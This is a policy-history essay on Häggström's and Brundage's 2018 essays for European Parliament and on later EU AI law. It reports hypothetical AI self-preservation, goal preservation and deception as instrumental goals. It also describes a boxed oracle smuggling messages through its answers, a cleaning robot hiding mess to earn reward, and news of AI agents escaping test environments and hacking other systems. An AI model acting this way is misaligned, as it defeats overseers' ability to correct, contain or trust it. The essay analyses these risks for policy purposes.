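A leisure society would depend on the work of AI systems, so Brundage asks whether their welfare matters, if they can have welfare at all. He thinks the question deserves serious study. He finds it compelling that a mind should not count for less merely because it runs on a chip instead of a brain, but he allows that the material may turn out to affect what kind of consciousness is possible.

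He suggests trying to build systems that cannot suffer even if they are conscious. This is difficult because nobody knows what makes a system suffer. If a company trained a model never to complain, that would remove the evidence of suffering, but the model might still suffer.

Brundage contrasts his leisure society with past ones, in which a few people lived well on the labour of slaves. The contrast holds only if the machines have no experiences or are content. He sees no contradiction in a highly intelligent system that works for human wellbeing without resentment. He may be right, but some people will think it wrong to create a thinking being to serve, even if it is happy to do so. Brundage also mentions that artificial minds might achieve greater wellbeing than humans, and replies that the universe is large enough for both to flourish.

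### Is AI necessary?

Brundage's working assumption is that none of these benefits is possible without AI. He uses it to argue against the view that AI is too risky to develop. In Elon University's canvass of expert opinion, an architect at a large technology company likewise called AI a prerequisite for a world where people can devote themselves to intellectual pursuits and leisure. Another respondent expected the improvements to arrive more slowly than enthusiasts think.

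The assumption is most plausible for task expedition, since some problems may be too complex for any human mind. It is least plausible for coordination. In 1987 governments agreed, without AI, to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and seismometers and satellites have monitored nuclear agreements for decades. Leisure has also grown without AI, though less than Keynes hoped. The average German worked more than 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and now works fewer than 1,400. Brundage concedes that politics alone could produce a leisure society, though with a lower standard of living. AI is probably necessary for the extreme versions of the benefits he expects, such as great wealth with no human work, and only helpful for the moderate ones.

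Even if AI is strictly necessary, this is only an argument for building it eventually, not for building it soon. Suppose a good future would last a million years. A 20-year delay would shorten it by 0.002%, so the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by even a hundredth of a percentage point. People alive today might see it differently. About 60 million people die each year, so 1.2 billion would die during the delay, and some might have lived to benefit from the medicine Brundage describes. How long to wait therefore depends largely on how much weight one gives to future generations.

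### A civilisation in space

In his conclusion, Brundage combines the benefits into a picture of a large, prosperous civilisation that has spread into space. AI would speed up the development of technology for settling space, and settlement would provide land, materials and opportunities for exploration. Cheaper goods and improvements to the human mind could lead to a new Renaissance. Agreements between countries, and perhaps one day between planets, would ban using AI as a weapon.

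Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, whom Brundage thanks for comments, estimated in 2013 how quickly such an expansion could begin. They considered dismantling Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. According to a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, they estimated about 36 years but did not account for refining the materials and building the infrastructure. The post's author thought the dismantling of Mercury unlikely and preferred to consider asteroids. Such calculations suggest that Brundage's civilisation is physically possible, but the 36-year estimate is not reliable enough to plan around.

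A civilisation can be enormous and rich without being especially good. Forethought's *Better Futures* separates the chance that humanity survives this century from the value of the future if it does. Its author thinks the chance of survival is above 80%, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of what the best feasible future would. Taking those figures as exact, the expected value is 8% of the best feasible. Making survival certain would raise it only to 10%, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16%. In his essay, Brundage writes much more about how wealthy and capable a future civilisation could be than about how its members would decide what to do with their wealth.

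Expansion could also undermine the cooperation he hopes for. A radio signal from Mars takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Earth, so an inspector there could report a broken agreement almost at once. The nearest other star is more than four light years away, so a settlement there could violate a treaty for over eight years before even a protest arrived from Earth. Brundage's agreements between planets are conceivable within the solar system, but a civilisation that spread much further would have to trust its members with very little monitoring.

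## How were the arguments shortened for legislators, and what was lost?

Both essays condense much longer work. Häggström had already written a book chapter on AI that drew heavily on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is more than 300 pages long. Brundage had just co-written a long policy report and cited several technical papers. Each fitted the subject into seven or eight pages for readers who might know nothing about it. Parliament officials then reduced the arguments to about a sentence each, and Giménez Barbat introduced all four essays in less than two pages.

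### What Häggström cut

Chapter 4 of *Here Be Dragons* begins a long way from dangerous machines. According to Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile but detailed review, Häggström spends ten pages on Georg Cantor's discovery that some infinite sets are larger than others and on Alan Turing's theory of computation. He goes on to computer hardware, jobs and the definition of intelligence before he reaches the goals of a superintelligent machine. For MEPs he kept the end of this and cut most of the preparation:

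| Subject | Longer sources | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of computation | Ten pages, with sketches of proofs | One mention of the Church-Turing thesis |
| Trends in computer hardware | Discussed, with warnings | Left out |
| Failed forecasts of human-level AI | Acknowledged | Left out |
| Speed of a takeoff | A chapter of Bostrom's book | One sentence |
| Rival AI projects | A chapter of Bostrom's book | Left out |
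| Experts' estimates of catastrophe | Given in Müller and Bostrom's survey | Left out |
| Final and instrumental goals | Explained at length | Kept, with few of the exceptions |

Häggström didn't need Cantor in the essay, but some of the other material he cut would have helped him against Bentley, who attacks people for thinking that faster computers will become intelligent by themselves. In his book, Häggström had called Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, one of several "nice pieces of curve-fitting" that could fail at any time, and had added that better hardware was not enough. MEPs who read only the collection could easily have taken him for one of Bentley's targets. He had also admitted that researchers had been wrongly predicting human-level AI for decades. He leaves this awkward fact out of the essay, but Bentley mentions it.

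Häggström keeps almost all of the theory of goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources as instrumental goals. Häggström combines better thinking and better technology into one item and adds keeping a low profile, which Bostrom discusses in his later book.

Bostrom also described two more hopeful ways to predict what a superintelligent machine would want. If its designers were competent enough to give it a particular goal, we could expect it to pursue that goal. If they built it by copying a human brain, it might inherit human motives. Häggström mentions brain imitation only as a way to build AGI, and he presents giving machines good goals as an unsolved problem rather than as a possible basis for prediction.

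### How fast, and how many machines?

Bostrom calls the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one days or less. He expresses its speed in a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. Suppose its intelligence *I* starts at 1, and people working alone would initially raise it by 1 a year. Three simple assumptions give very different results:

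| Assumption | Rate | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work, and it stays equally hard | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| The machine does the work, and it stays equally hard | *I* | 2.7 | 7.4 | 22,000 |
| The machine does the work, which gets harder in proportion to *I*² | 1/*I* | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

A machine that improves itself may or may not cause an intelligence explosion. Bostrom thought an explosive takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but he gave reasons that readers could dispute.

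The speed of the takeoff also affects how many powerful machines there will be. If the takeoff lasts a week, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival will finish long before the rival begins. If it lasts ten years, the rival will start when the leader still has nine and a half years to go. Several projects might then develop side by side and limit each other's power. Governments would also have time to react, whereas in a very fast takeoff only laws already in force could help.

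Häggström spends a section of his essay on when superintelligence might arrive, but only a sentence on how quickly the transition might happen. In his paperclip story, the machine becomes superintelligent quickly, is the first in the world to do so, and immediately starts converting the planet into paperclips. A reader who remembers only the story will remember a fast takeoff with no rivals, although Häggström argues for neither.

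### More certain than his own research

Häggström is more definite in one place in the essay than in his technical work. He tells MEPs that we can hope to keep a superintelligent machine in a box, with only a narrow channel of communication to the outside world, for a rather short time at best. *Three papers on AI futurology* (Häggström, 2017) summarises a paper from the same six months about a particularly strict box, in which the machine can only answer yes or no and its operators reset it after every answer.

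A machine that could plan 20 such answers together could send any one of about a million messages (2²⁰). Resetting makes this much harder, because the machine forgets what it has already said. Häggström concluded that the machine might in principle smuggle out a dangerous message, but that it was unclear whether it could in practice. This doesn't contradict the essay, which is about boxes in general. But lawmakers can require companies to contain their machines, and they would have learned from the essay only that containment does not work for long.

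Häggström also avoids saying how likely a catastrophe is. He reports the median date for human-level AI from Müller and Bostrom's survey, but not the 8% chance of existential catastrophe that the surveyed researchers gave on average. MEPs have to compare this danger with others, which is hard when "plausible" could mean 1% or 40%.

### What Brundage cut

Brundage cut most heavily where he describes the dangers. On the control problem, he cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues use a cleaning robot as their example. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. If it gets a reward for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up. It might stick a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting with ways to mop. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory. The researchers also ask how it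 could learn to throw away sweet wrappers but not mobile phones if nobody has time to check all its decisions.

Brundage's essay shortens this to part of a sentence about systems that cause harm while they learn or misinterpret what people ask of them. MEPs had voted on rules for robots only a year earlier, so the cleaning robot would have been a good way to show them that controlling AI systems was already an ordinary engineering problem.

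Brundage gives malicious uses only a few words and a reference because he wanted to write about benefits. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with many co-authors, covers the misuse of AI in about a hundred pages on attacks on computers, physical attacks with drones and other machines, and political uses such as propaganda and surveillance.

On the danger of concentrated wealth and power, Brundage cites a 2017 policy paper by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. They argue that everyone should share in the benefits of superintelligence because everyone will be exposed to the risks, and that the gains could be large enough to satisfy many different interests. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, one per cent of it would be ten times today's entire output, so the winners could be extremely generous and hardly notice. Brundage keeps the conclusion, warning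 countries not to lose sight of the much larger gains available to everyone, but omits the argument that the winners could easily afford to share.

### How each author leads the reader

Before making their own cases, Häggström gives one paragraph to the benefits of AI and Brundage gives one short section to its dangers.

Häggström then moves from familiar risks to superintelligence. By this point, MEPs have read about lost jobs and new weapons, and have probably agreed that AI can be dangerous. This makes the risk from superintelligence easier to accept without giving them more reason to believe in it, because drivers could lose their jobs even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. Häggström is fair about this and tells readers that the third risk is more exotic and speculative.

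He also splits the question into whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether it could then do something dangerous. The danger is real only if the answer to both is yes. Bentley had denied the first part and Pinker the second, and the workshop audience had heard both men. Readers can also use the split to make their own estimate. Someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, should put the risk at 10%.

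Häggström's replies to Pinker and Bentley made the essay lively but took space he could have given to stronger critics. Pinker's remarks about stupid systems are easy to refute. The four challenges to the theory of goals that Häggström examined soon afterwards are much harder to refute, and MEPs would not have learned about them from the essay. Someone who reads only his replies may think no serious objections exist.

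Brundage labels the benefits of AI "task expedition", "improved coordination" and "leisure society". These labels are easy to remember and repeat, and most of the dangers have none, which makes it even easier to forget that he has assumed the dangers will be avoided.

### Jobs

Häggström expected driverless vehicles to threaten the jobs of millions of lorry, bus and taxi drivers within perhaps 20 years, and he expected similar changes in other occupations. Machines have replaced workers before, but he thought this time might be different because they were also taking over intellectual work, and doing so faster. People might not find new kinds of work quickly enough. In the long run, machines might do every job better than people. Society would then have to find a way to live without work, and to get there without unprecedented inequality and unrest.

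Debunking Denialism compares the version of this argument in Häggström's book to the beliefs of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early 1800s. The reviewer answers that machines make goods cheaper, leaving people more money to spend on other things, and that companies that become more efficient can expand and hire. If workers cannot adapt quickly enough, the reviewer's remedy is better education and retraining.

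Both of them have a point, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose automation destroys 2% of jobs a year, and everyone who loses a job finds another after one year. At any time, about 2% of workers will be unemployed because of automation. If it destroys 6% of jobs a year and retraining takes three years, the figure is about 15%, even though everyone eventually finds work. Cutting retraining to one year would bring it below 6%. But retraining helps only while there are still jobs that people do better or more cheaply than machines, so it does not address Häggström's long-run scenario.

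Estimates of how much work AI can take over still vary widely. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu's claim that only 5% of jobs can be automated with McKinsey's projection that up to 30% of American working hours could be automated by 2030. These figures measure different things, since AI could do 30% of the work in every job without eliminating any. Despite the uncertainty, the centre wants Europe to prepare for disruption, as it does for pandemics and energy shortages that may never come. Häggström makes much the same argument for preparing for superintelligence.

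### Weapons

Häggström quotes a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, which he signed along with thousands of other scientists. They warned that if any major military power pressed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be practically inevitable. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons don't require expensive or hard-to-obtain materials, so they would become as common as Kalashnikov rifles and eventually reach the black market. Terrorists could use them for assassinations, dictators to control their populations, and warlords to kill members of one ethnic group.

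Pinker claimed that only a madman would build such weapons. Häggström cited the Manhattan Project against this, and replied that Pinker was ignoring how the military-industrial complex works and how arms races lead sane people to build terrible weapons for fear that their rivals will build them first.

The letter also contains a reply that Häggström doesn't spell out, which is that a weapon may take a large team to design but can be bought without one. Pinker was talking about who could build a swarm of killer robots, while the signatories also worried about who would end up with it. Both sides in Ukraine have since used huge numbers of cheap drones, some of which can steer themselves towards a target at the end of the flight. These aren't the face-recognising swarms Pinker had in mind, but governments and ordinary companies developed them, not madmen.

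### The fifty trillion dollars

Häggström's main evidence for the benefits of AI is an estimate that innovations in AI and robotics would be worth $50 trillion worldwide over ten years. He attributes it to a 2013 report by the consultancy McKinsey, but also cites a 2015 blog post by Omohundro, whose theory he uses to explain the danger. Omohundro's headline contains the $50 trillion. In its report, *Disruptive technologies*, McKinsey gave a range for each technology's potential value in a single year, 2025:

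| Technology | Potential value in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Automation of knowledge work | $5.2–6.7 trillion |
| Advanced robotics | $1.7–4.5 trillion |
| Autonomous vehicles | $0.2–1.9 trillion |
| Total | $7.1–13.1 trillion |

The middle of the total range is about $10 trillion. If the yearly value rose steadily from nothing in 2015 to $10 trillion in 2025, it would add up to $50 trillion over the decade. Omohundro may have reached his figure in a similar way. The same calculation gives roughly $35 trillion for the low end of the range and $65 trillion for the high end. McKinsey was also estimating potential value, not forecasting it, and it counted benefits to consumers that do not show up in GDP. MEPs saw neither the range nor these qualifications.

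Häggström suspected the figure was too low, because machine learning had advanced unexpectedly quickly since 2013. He also warned that economic growth does not automatically improve people's lives. Later figures are hard to compare with his. *Assessing the Economic impact of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives McKinsey's 2018 estimates of the potential gain in world GDP by 2030: about $9 trillion from automation and $6 trillion from new products and services, before subtracting the costs of the transition. These are amounts for one year, so they don't show that McKinsey had become more cautious.

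The foreword to the Spanish edition gives yet another number. Giménez Barbat writes that Häggström cites a McKinsey study which conservatively puts the value added by AI at 30,000 million dollars, or $30 billion, which is less than Apple's profit in 2017. The Spanish version of Häggström's essay has the correct figure, *50 billones*, or $50 trillion. Confusing the Spanish *billón*, which means a trillion, with the English "billion" would have produced $50 billion, not $30 billion. The Spanish text alone does not show whether Giménez Barbat, an editor or a translator made the mistake.

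### What one MEP took from the essays

The foreword is also rare evidence of how a legislator read the collection. Giménez Barbat had asked for the workshop and taken part in it, so she knew the arguments better than almost any other MEP. She relies on Bentley to present the existential threat as a myth, and describes the fear as a belief that superintelligence will *inevitably* turn against humanity. Häggström, however, says only that a catastrophe is plausible enough to be worth preventing.

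Her foreword mentions Häggström's essay only for the McKinsey figure on economic benefits, although he had come to warn the Parliament about human extinction.

She summarizes Brundage's argument better. She quotes his warning about malicious uses and says that we can be very optimistic if a series of conditions is met. But she doesn't list the conditions, and she then writes that AI *will* solve complex problems and prevent prejudice and abuse by taking over certain decisions, whereas Brundage had said that it could do so. His leisure society, in which nobody has to work, seems to have become a "society of wellbeing", which sounds closer to an ordinary European welfare state.

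Giménez Barbat heard Häggström speak, published his essay and introduced it in her foreword without telling readers what he had argued. One foreword can't show how hundreds of other MEPs read the essays, if they read them at all. She had a political interest in optimism from the start, and people write forewords partly to promote a publication.

### Shorter still

Parliament officials had to be even briefer. In its report on the workshop, STOA (2017) summarised Brundage as saying that AI could affect our lives in many ways, and that we should think carefully about how to maximise the benefits and limit the problems. This leaves out his claim about how large the benefits could be, so hardly anyone would disagree with it. The report's sentence on Häggström, which says that the chances of significant harm may be small, is closer to his argument, although he gives no such estimate in the essay.

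In *Why artificial intelligence matters*, a briefing for the Parliament, Boucher (2019) compared AI tools for diagnosing cancer with self-replicating robots that could have extreme implications "centuries from now". He called the robots "a speculated and unlikely future", but added that all kinds of AI were worth discussing. In an essay that Boucher had edited a year earlier, Häggström wrote about superintelligence, which need not involve self-replicating robots, and warned readers not to assume that an uncertain date is a distant one.

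### What gets lawmakers' attention

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) tested what kind of message interests legislators. The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, to email more than 7,000 American state legislators. Some of the emails told a story about AI and others contained expert information, while a control group received neither. Stories and expert information increased engagement, such as clicking on links or registering for a webinar, by similar amounts.

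This suggests that Häggström was right to use a story as well as surveys, and that Brundage might have gained from telling one. But someone who clicks on a link may not read the text, let alone remember its conditions. The emails were also not about human extinction, so we can't tell from them whether a story as odd as the paperclip factory attracts lawmakers or puts them off.

The way organisers frame a meeting may matter too. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a meeting that British parliamentarians held in July 2017, three months before the Brussels workshop. Martin Rees, the astronomer and member of the House of Lords, chaired it, and Bostrom spoke in person, along with Shahar Avin, Joanna Bryson and Edward Felten. They discussed how to make AI safe for humans, which leads to a discussion of possible remedies, whereas STOA's question about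 optimism led to a discussion of whether people should worry.

Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, gave a more recent account in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She and her colleagues had been meeting British parliamentarians one by one or in small groups since late 2024. She found that very few of them were up to date on AI and its risks, so explanations had to start from the basics, as they did in Brussels. In these meetings, lawmakers can ask how fast a takeoff might be or how likely a catastrophe is, questions that Häggström's essay leaves open. But García Martínez is a campaigner reporting on her own work, and lawmakers who agree to a briefing on the threat from AI are probably more receptive than those who don't reply.

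## What did the authors ask legislators to do, and what has the EU done since?

Häggström wanted people to take the danger of an AI catastrophe seriously and start working on it, and Brundage named problems that somebody would have to solve, but neither proposed a law, a budget or an agency for MEPs to vote on. The EU has since passed a law that deals with some of what worried them, but there is hardly any evidence that the essays influenced it.

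### What the two essays ask for

In Bentley and colleagues, Häggström asks people to find out how serious the risk from superintelligence is and how to prevent it, and to discuss it openly as they do. He also wants work on alignment to begin at once. He doesn't say who should do this work or pay for it, and he leaves open who should choose a superintelligent machine's goals, which lawmakers might regard as their decision. His only direct advice to readers is to read more, starting with a chapter of his own book and then the books by Bostrom and Tegmark.

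He came closest to proposing a definite policy when he discussed weapons. He quotes a 2015 open letter, which he signed, that ends by calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The passage he chose for MEPs stops before that call, so they did not learn that he and the other signatories wanted a ban.

Brundage's requests are harder to find, because he spends most of his essay on what happens after people have solved the problems. His conditions give lawmakers goals but not the steps to reach them. He lists possible responses to full automation, such as a basic income, without recommending any. His most practical suggestion is that governments could use AI to check whether countries are keeping agreements on arms control, environmental repair and cybercrime. His firmest position is that people should not let the risks of AI stop them from developing it.

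### Metzinger's fifteen recommendations

Metzinger wrote for the same readers at about the same length, and gave them 15 numbered recommendations. Metzinger (2018), in *Fifteen Recommendations*, published a condensed English version later that year. They fall into these groups:

| Problem | What the EU should do |
|---|---|
| Falling safety standards | Write a European AI charter immediately, lead the way to a global one, and reduce mistrust between countries |
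| Arms race | Ban research on offensive autonomous weapons, fund research on how much autonomy is acceptable in defensive ones, and use diplomacy to prevent a race |
| Artificial consciousness | Ban research that risks creating it, and fund research on what it is and on the ethics of it |
| Social cohesion | Distribute the gains from AI fairly, and study a basic income and retraining |
| Research ethics and slow government | Give researchers a code of conduct, train specialists in AI ethics, and design institutions that can react faster |

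The global charter matters most to Metzinger's argument. If Europe alone had strict safety standards, companies could move their research to countries with lax ones, much as they move profits to avoid tax. He thought this problem was the least likely to be solved, and he wanted a European charter as a first step towards rules that would bind every country doing the research. He was more pessimistic still when he later expanded his Brussels lecture into *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*. There he singled out seven of the fifteen recommendations, including the global charter and the weapons ban, as especially unlikely to be realised soon enough to be useful.

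None of the fifteen mentions superintelligence. Metzinger does ask when it would be rational to give up a line of research altogether, and one of his examples is a system that improves itself explosively without being reliably aligned with human values. He points out that scientists can choose to stop, as influenza researchers did when they voluntarily paused experiments that could have made viruses more dangerous. But he calls deciding what would justify such a pause one of the hardest theoretical problems, and makes no recommendation about it. So nobody in the collection offered a specific policy for the danger that Häggström had come to Brussels to describe.

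A month earlier, Brundage had advised policymakers in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report of about a hundred pages that he co-led. Its first recommendation is that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses. Its second is that researchers let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and contact the relevant people when they can foresee harm. Brundage and his co-authors also wanted AI researchers to borrow good practices from fields such as computer security, and more kinds of experts to join the discussion. They rightly called these recommendations "initial" and "high-level". Even in a report this long, they mostly recommended that people talk to each other and do more research, so the STOA essay's shortness can't be the only reason it proposes no law.

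### Should they have asked for more?

STOA asked whether people should fear AI, a question that could be answered without drafting legislation. Neither man was a lawyer, and in March 2018 it was far from clear what a law should cover. The systems that worry people most today grew out of language models, and OpenAI published its first GPT model only that June. A law against dangerous superintelligence written in 2018 might well have covered robots or game-playing programs instead. Häggström also thought superintelligence might be centuries away, which would have made a law harder to justify.

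However, the European Parliament advertised the collection as four perspectives on whether to fear AI "and how we should proceed with its development", so readers could reasonably expect some advice on how to proceed.

The uncertainty is also a better reason for having no law than for having no research budget. Governments normally fund research into problems nobody understands. On 25 April 2018, a month after the collection appeared, the Commission announced it would raise its AI investment to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020. One per cent of that would have provided €15 million for alignment research. MEPs negotiate the EU's budget every year and can add small pilot projects to it, so they could have acted on a request for such funding without waiting for the Commission to propose a law.

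Häggström argued that work on alignment had to start early, and he was addressing people with influence over research money, so he should have asked them to fund it. Brundage had more reason for not doing so, since he had said from the start that he would look mainly at the benefits.

### From an unlikely future to a presidential speech

For the first few years, Parliament officials mentioned the danger Häggström had described and then set it aside. In his March 2019 briefing, Boucher called extreme scenarios speculative and unlikely, but conceded that some possible outcomes are so serious that they demand reflection even if they are very improbable. He repeated this in *Artificial Intelligence*, a longer STOA study from June 2020, and added that such outcomes also demand preparation. That is close to what Häggström had asked for, although Boucher also wrote that the AI of the day presented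 no such risks.

In June 2018 the Commission appointed Metzinger to a group of 52 experts who would write ethics guidelines for AI. He helped to draft a list of "red lines", which included autonomous weapons that kill, governments that score their citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. In an April 2019 newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he complained that industry representatives had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines, which are voluntary, refer to "critical concerns" instead.

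The Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act, in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use, such as recruitment, credit or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. A year later, a special committee of the Parliament finished an 18-month inquiry into AI and adopted its recommendations by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a news item about the vote, the committee wanted the public debate to focus on AI's "enormous potential to complement humans" and warned that the EU had fallen behind in the global race. The item mentions mass surveillance, dominant technology companies and autonomous weapons, but not the loss of human control.

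ChatGPT came out that November, and the tone changed quickly. In European Parliament (2023), a call to action published in April, MEPs asked democratic countries to think about how to govern "very powerful" AI and invited all countries, including undemocratic ones, to show restraint. They also told companies to keep control over how their AI evolved. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, alluded to the risk of human extinction in her State of the Union address. CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank, found this worrying and complained that fear of a rogue superintelligence was increasingly shaping how decision-makers saw AI. Bentley would have agreed, but the complaint shows that decision-makers were taking the subject much more seriously than at the time of Boucher's briefing.

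### Loss of control becomes a legal category

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. By then, the Parliament and the member states had added rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days.

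The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The preamble to the Act mentions models that copy themselves and problems of control relating to alignment with human intentions, a concept Häggström had to explain to MEPs from scratch in 2018.

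A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They agree to assess four dangers in particular: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The last means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Several of the causes listed in the code correspond closely to the instrumental goals in Häggström's essay:

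| Häggström, 2018 | Code of practice, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Survival | People losing the ability to shut the model down |
| Getting resources | Power-seeking behaviour |
| Improving its own software and hardware | Self-improvement |
| Preserving its final goal | Resistance to changes in its goals |
| Keeping a low profile | Deception |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Each signatory must set its own limit on acceptable risk in advance and must not release a model that exceeds it. Signatories don't have to prove that a model is aligned, because nobody knows how to do that.

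The EU has done much less about Häggström's request for research. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing models for these dangers, including loss of control. That February, von der Leyen had announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres for training very large models. The fund is more than 2,000 times the size of the contracts, although some of its money is to come from private investors and the contracts are only part of what the EU spends on safety. Testing may also reveal that a model resists being switched off, but alignment research is still needed to find out how to build one that doesn't.

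### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

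The first big test may come soon. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Häggström warned in his essay that people could keep a superintelligent machine confined only briefly, but these agents got out without being superintelligent.

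It is uncertain whether the Act covers such cases. The Next Web reported in October 2026 (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*) that the Commission had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, but that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers this testing. The exemption is meant to let scientists experiment without doing paperwork for a product they may never sell. But in the paperclip story, the machine becomes superintelligent while its engineers are still improving it. If the lawyers are right, a company could build an extremely dangerous model and avoid the rules meant for such models by using it only internally.

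On the other hand, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for systemic risk, and those who signed the code agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. An agent that breaks into somebody else's computer has also fairly clearly acted outside the laboratory. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so the Commission, and eventually the courts, will have to decide what counts as research.

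### Concentrated power

Brundage worried about the concentration of power and wealth, which the EU has addressed mostly by regulating large internet companies. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 restricts how companies such as Google and Meta can use their dominance. For example, they can't combine personal data from different services without consent. The Act was written with search engines, app stores and social networks in mind. The AI Act bans governments and companies from scoring people by their social behaviour, which was one of Metzinger's red lines, and limits how the police can use live facial recognition.

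However, the AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European government that wanted to automate surveillance the way Brundage feared would very likely say it was protecting national security.

No EU law prevents one developer from getting far ahead of the others. The gigafactories could help by giving Europe developers of its own, but they would also add competitors to the race. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, more competitors usually make the race more dangerous. The EU has even less control over who benefits from AI. Metzinger wanted it to distribute the gains fairly, but EU tax laws need the unanimous agreement of the member states, and most redistribution takes place within countries.

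### Weapons and races

In September 2018, six months after the collection appeared, the Parliament called for international negotiations on a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The European Defence Fund, which has paid for military research since 2021, may not support the development of weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control, though it may fund defensive countermeasures. Metzinger had recommended banning such research throughout the EU. The fund only refuses to pay for it, so national governments and private investors still can. Helsing, a German company founded in 2021, has supplied Ukraine with attack drones that use AI.

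The nearest thing to a global charter is a convention on AI and human rights by the Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU. The EU, the United States and Britain signed it in September 2024. The treaty is binding, but it leaves out national defence and does nothing to stop countries from racing to build more powerful AI.

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, politicians promised to invest billions in AI, including through the gigafactory fund, rather than holding back. In his talk in Lund three months later, Häggström called the summit a low point. He said that politicians had set safety aside while trying to outbid each other on investment, and he was most disturbed by the open contempt for AI safety shown by the American vice-president, JD Vance.

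Brundage suggested using AI to enforce agreements, and the EU has got furthest with this in farming. Since 2023, member states have had to use satellite images, many of which software analyses automatically, to check that farmers do what their subsidies pay for. This works because the farmers have agreed to the rules and the authorities can withhold their money. Boucher warned in 2019 that banning a dangerous kind of AI might drive the research underground or abroad. Such a ban would also be harder to check than farming rules, because satellite images can show whether a meadow has been mown but not what a company is training in a data centre.

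### Stuart Russell in Brussels

In February 2026 Stuart Russell told MEPs in Brussels that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control", and that history might record this as the greatest moral failure of any government. At the same meeting, Maxime Fournes, chief executive of the campaign group PauseAI, asked for a pause in the development of superintelligence. PauseAI describes the meeting in *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.

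Häggström avoided giving a number in 2018, but Russell said most experts put the chance of extinction at between 10% and 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. He overstated the agreement. In the large 2023 survey, at most about half of the researchers put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more, which is still alarming.

The MEPs who replied were far more receptive than Pinker and Bentley had been. Ondřej Kolář said something terrible might happen if they did not regulate the pace of development. Saskia Bricmont saw political momentum towards a moratorium, and Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI Act, agreed that a loss of control was a real threat. But people who attend a meeting about the dangers of AI are likely to be worried already, and the Parliament did not vote on anything.

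Fournes argued that the AI Act was not designed for the race to superintelligence, and that the EU has more influence than people think. Manufacturers need machines from the Dutch company ASML to produce the most advanced chips, and those machines use optics from the German company Zeiss. Control over the machines is a stronger form of pressure than any charter, because a country that rejects European rules still needs the chips. But the EU would need Dutch consent to use this influence, because the Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences. The EU would also find it difficult to use against the United States, because the machines contain American parts. PauseAI quotes a White House adviser who had just said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

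### Did the essays influence any of this?

Two later EU documents refer to the collection, both written by Boucher, its editor. His 2019 briefing links to it on the last page, apparently in a passage about artificial consciousness and suffering, which was Metzinger's subject. His 2020 study, *Artificial Intelligence*, cites Häggström's essay in a footnote as the source for the paperclip story, and lists the collection and the report on malicious use among its key references.

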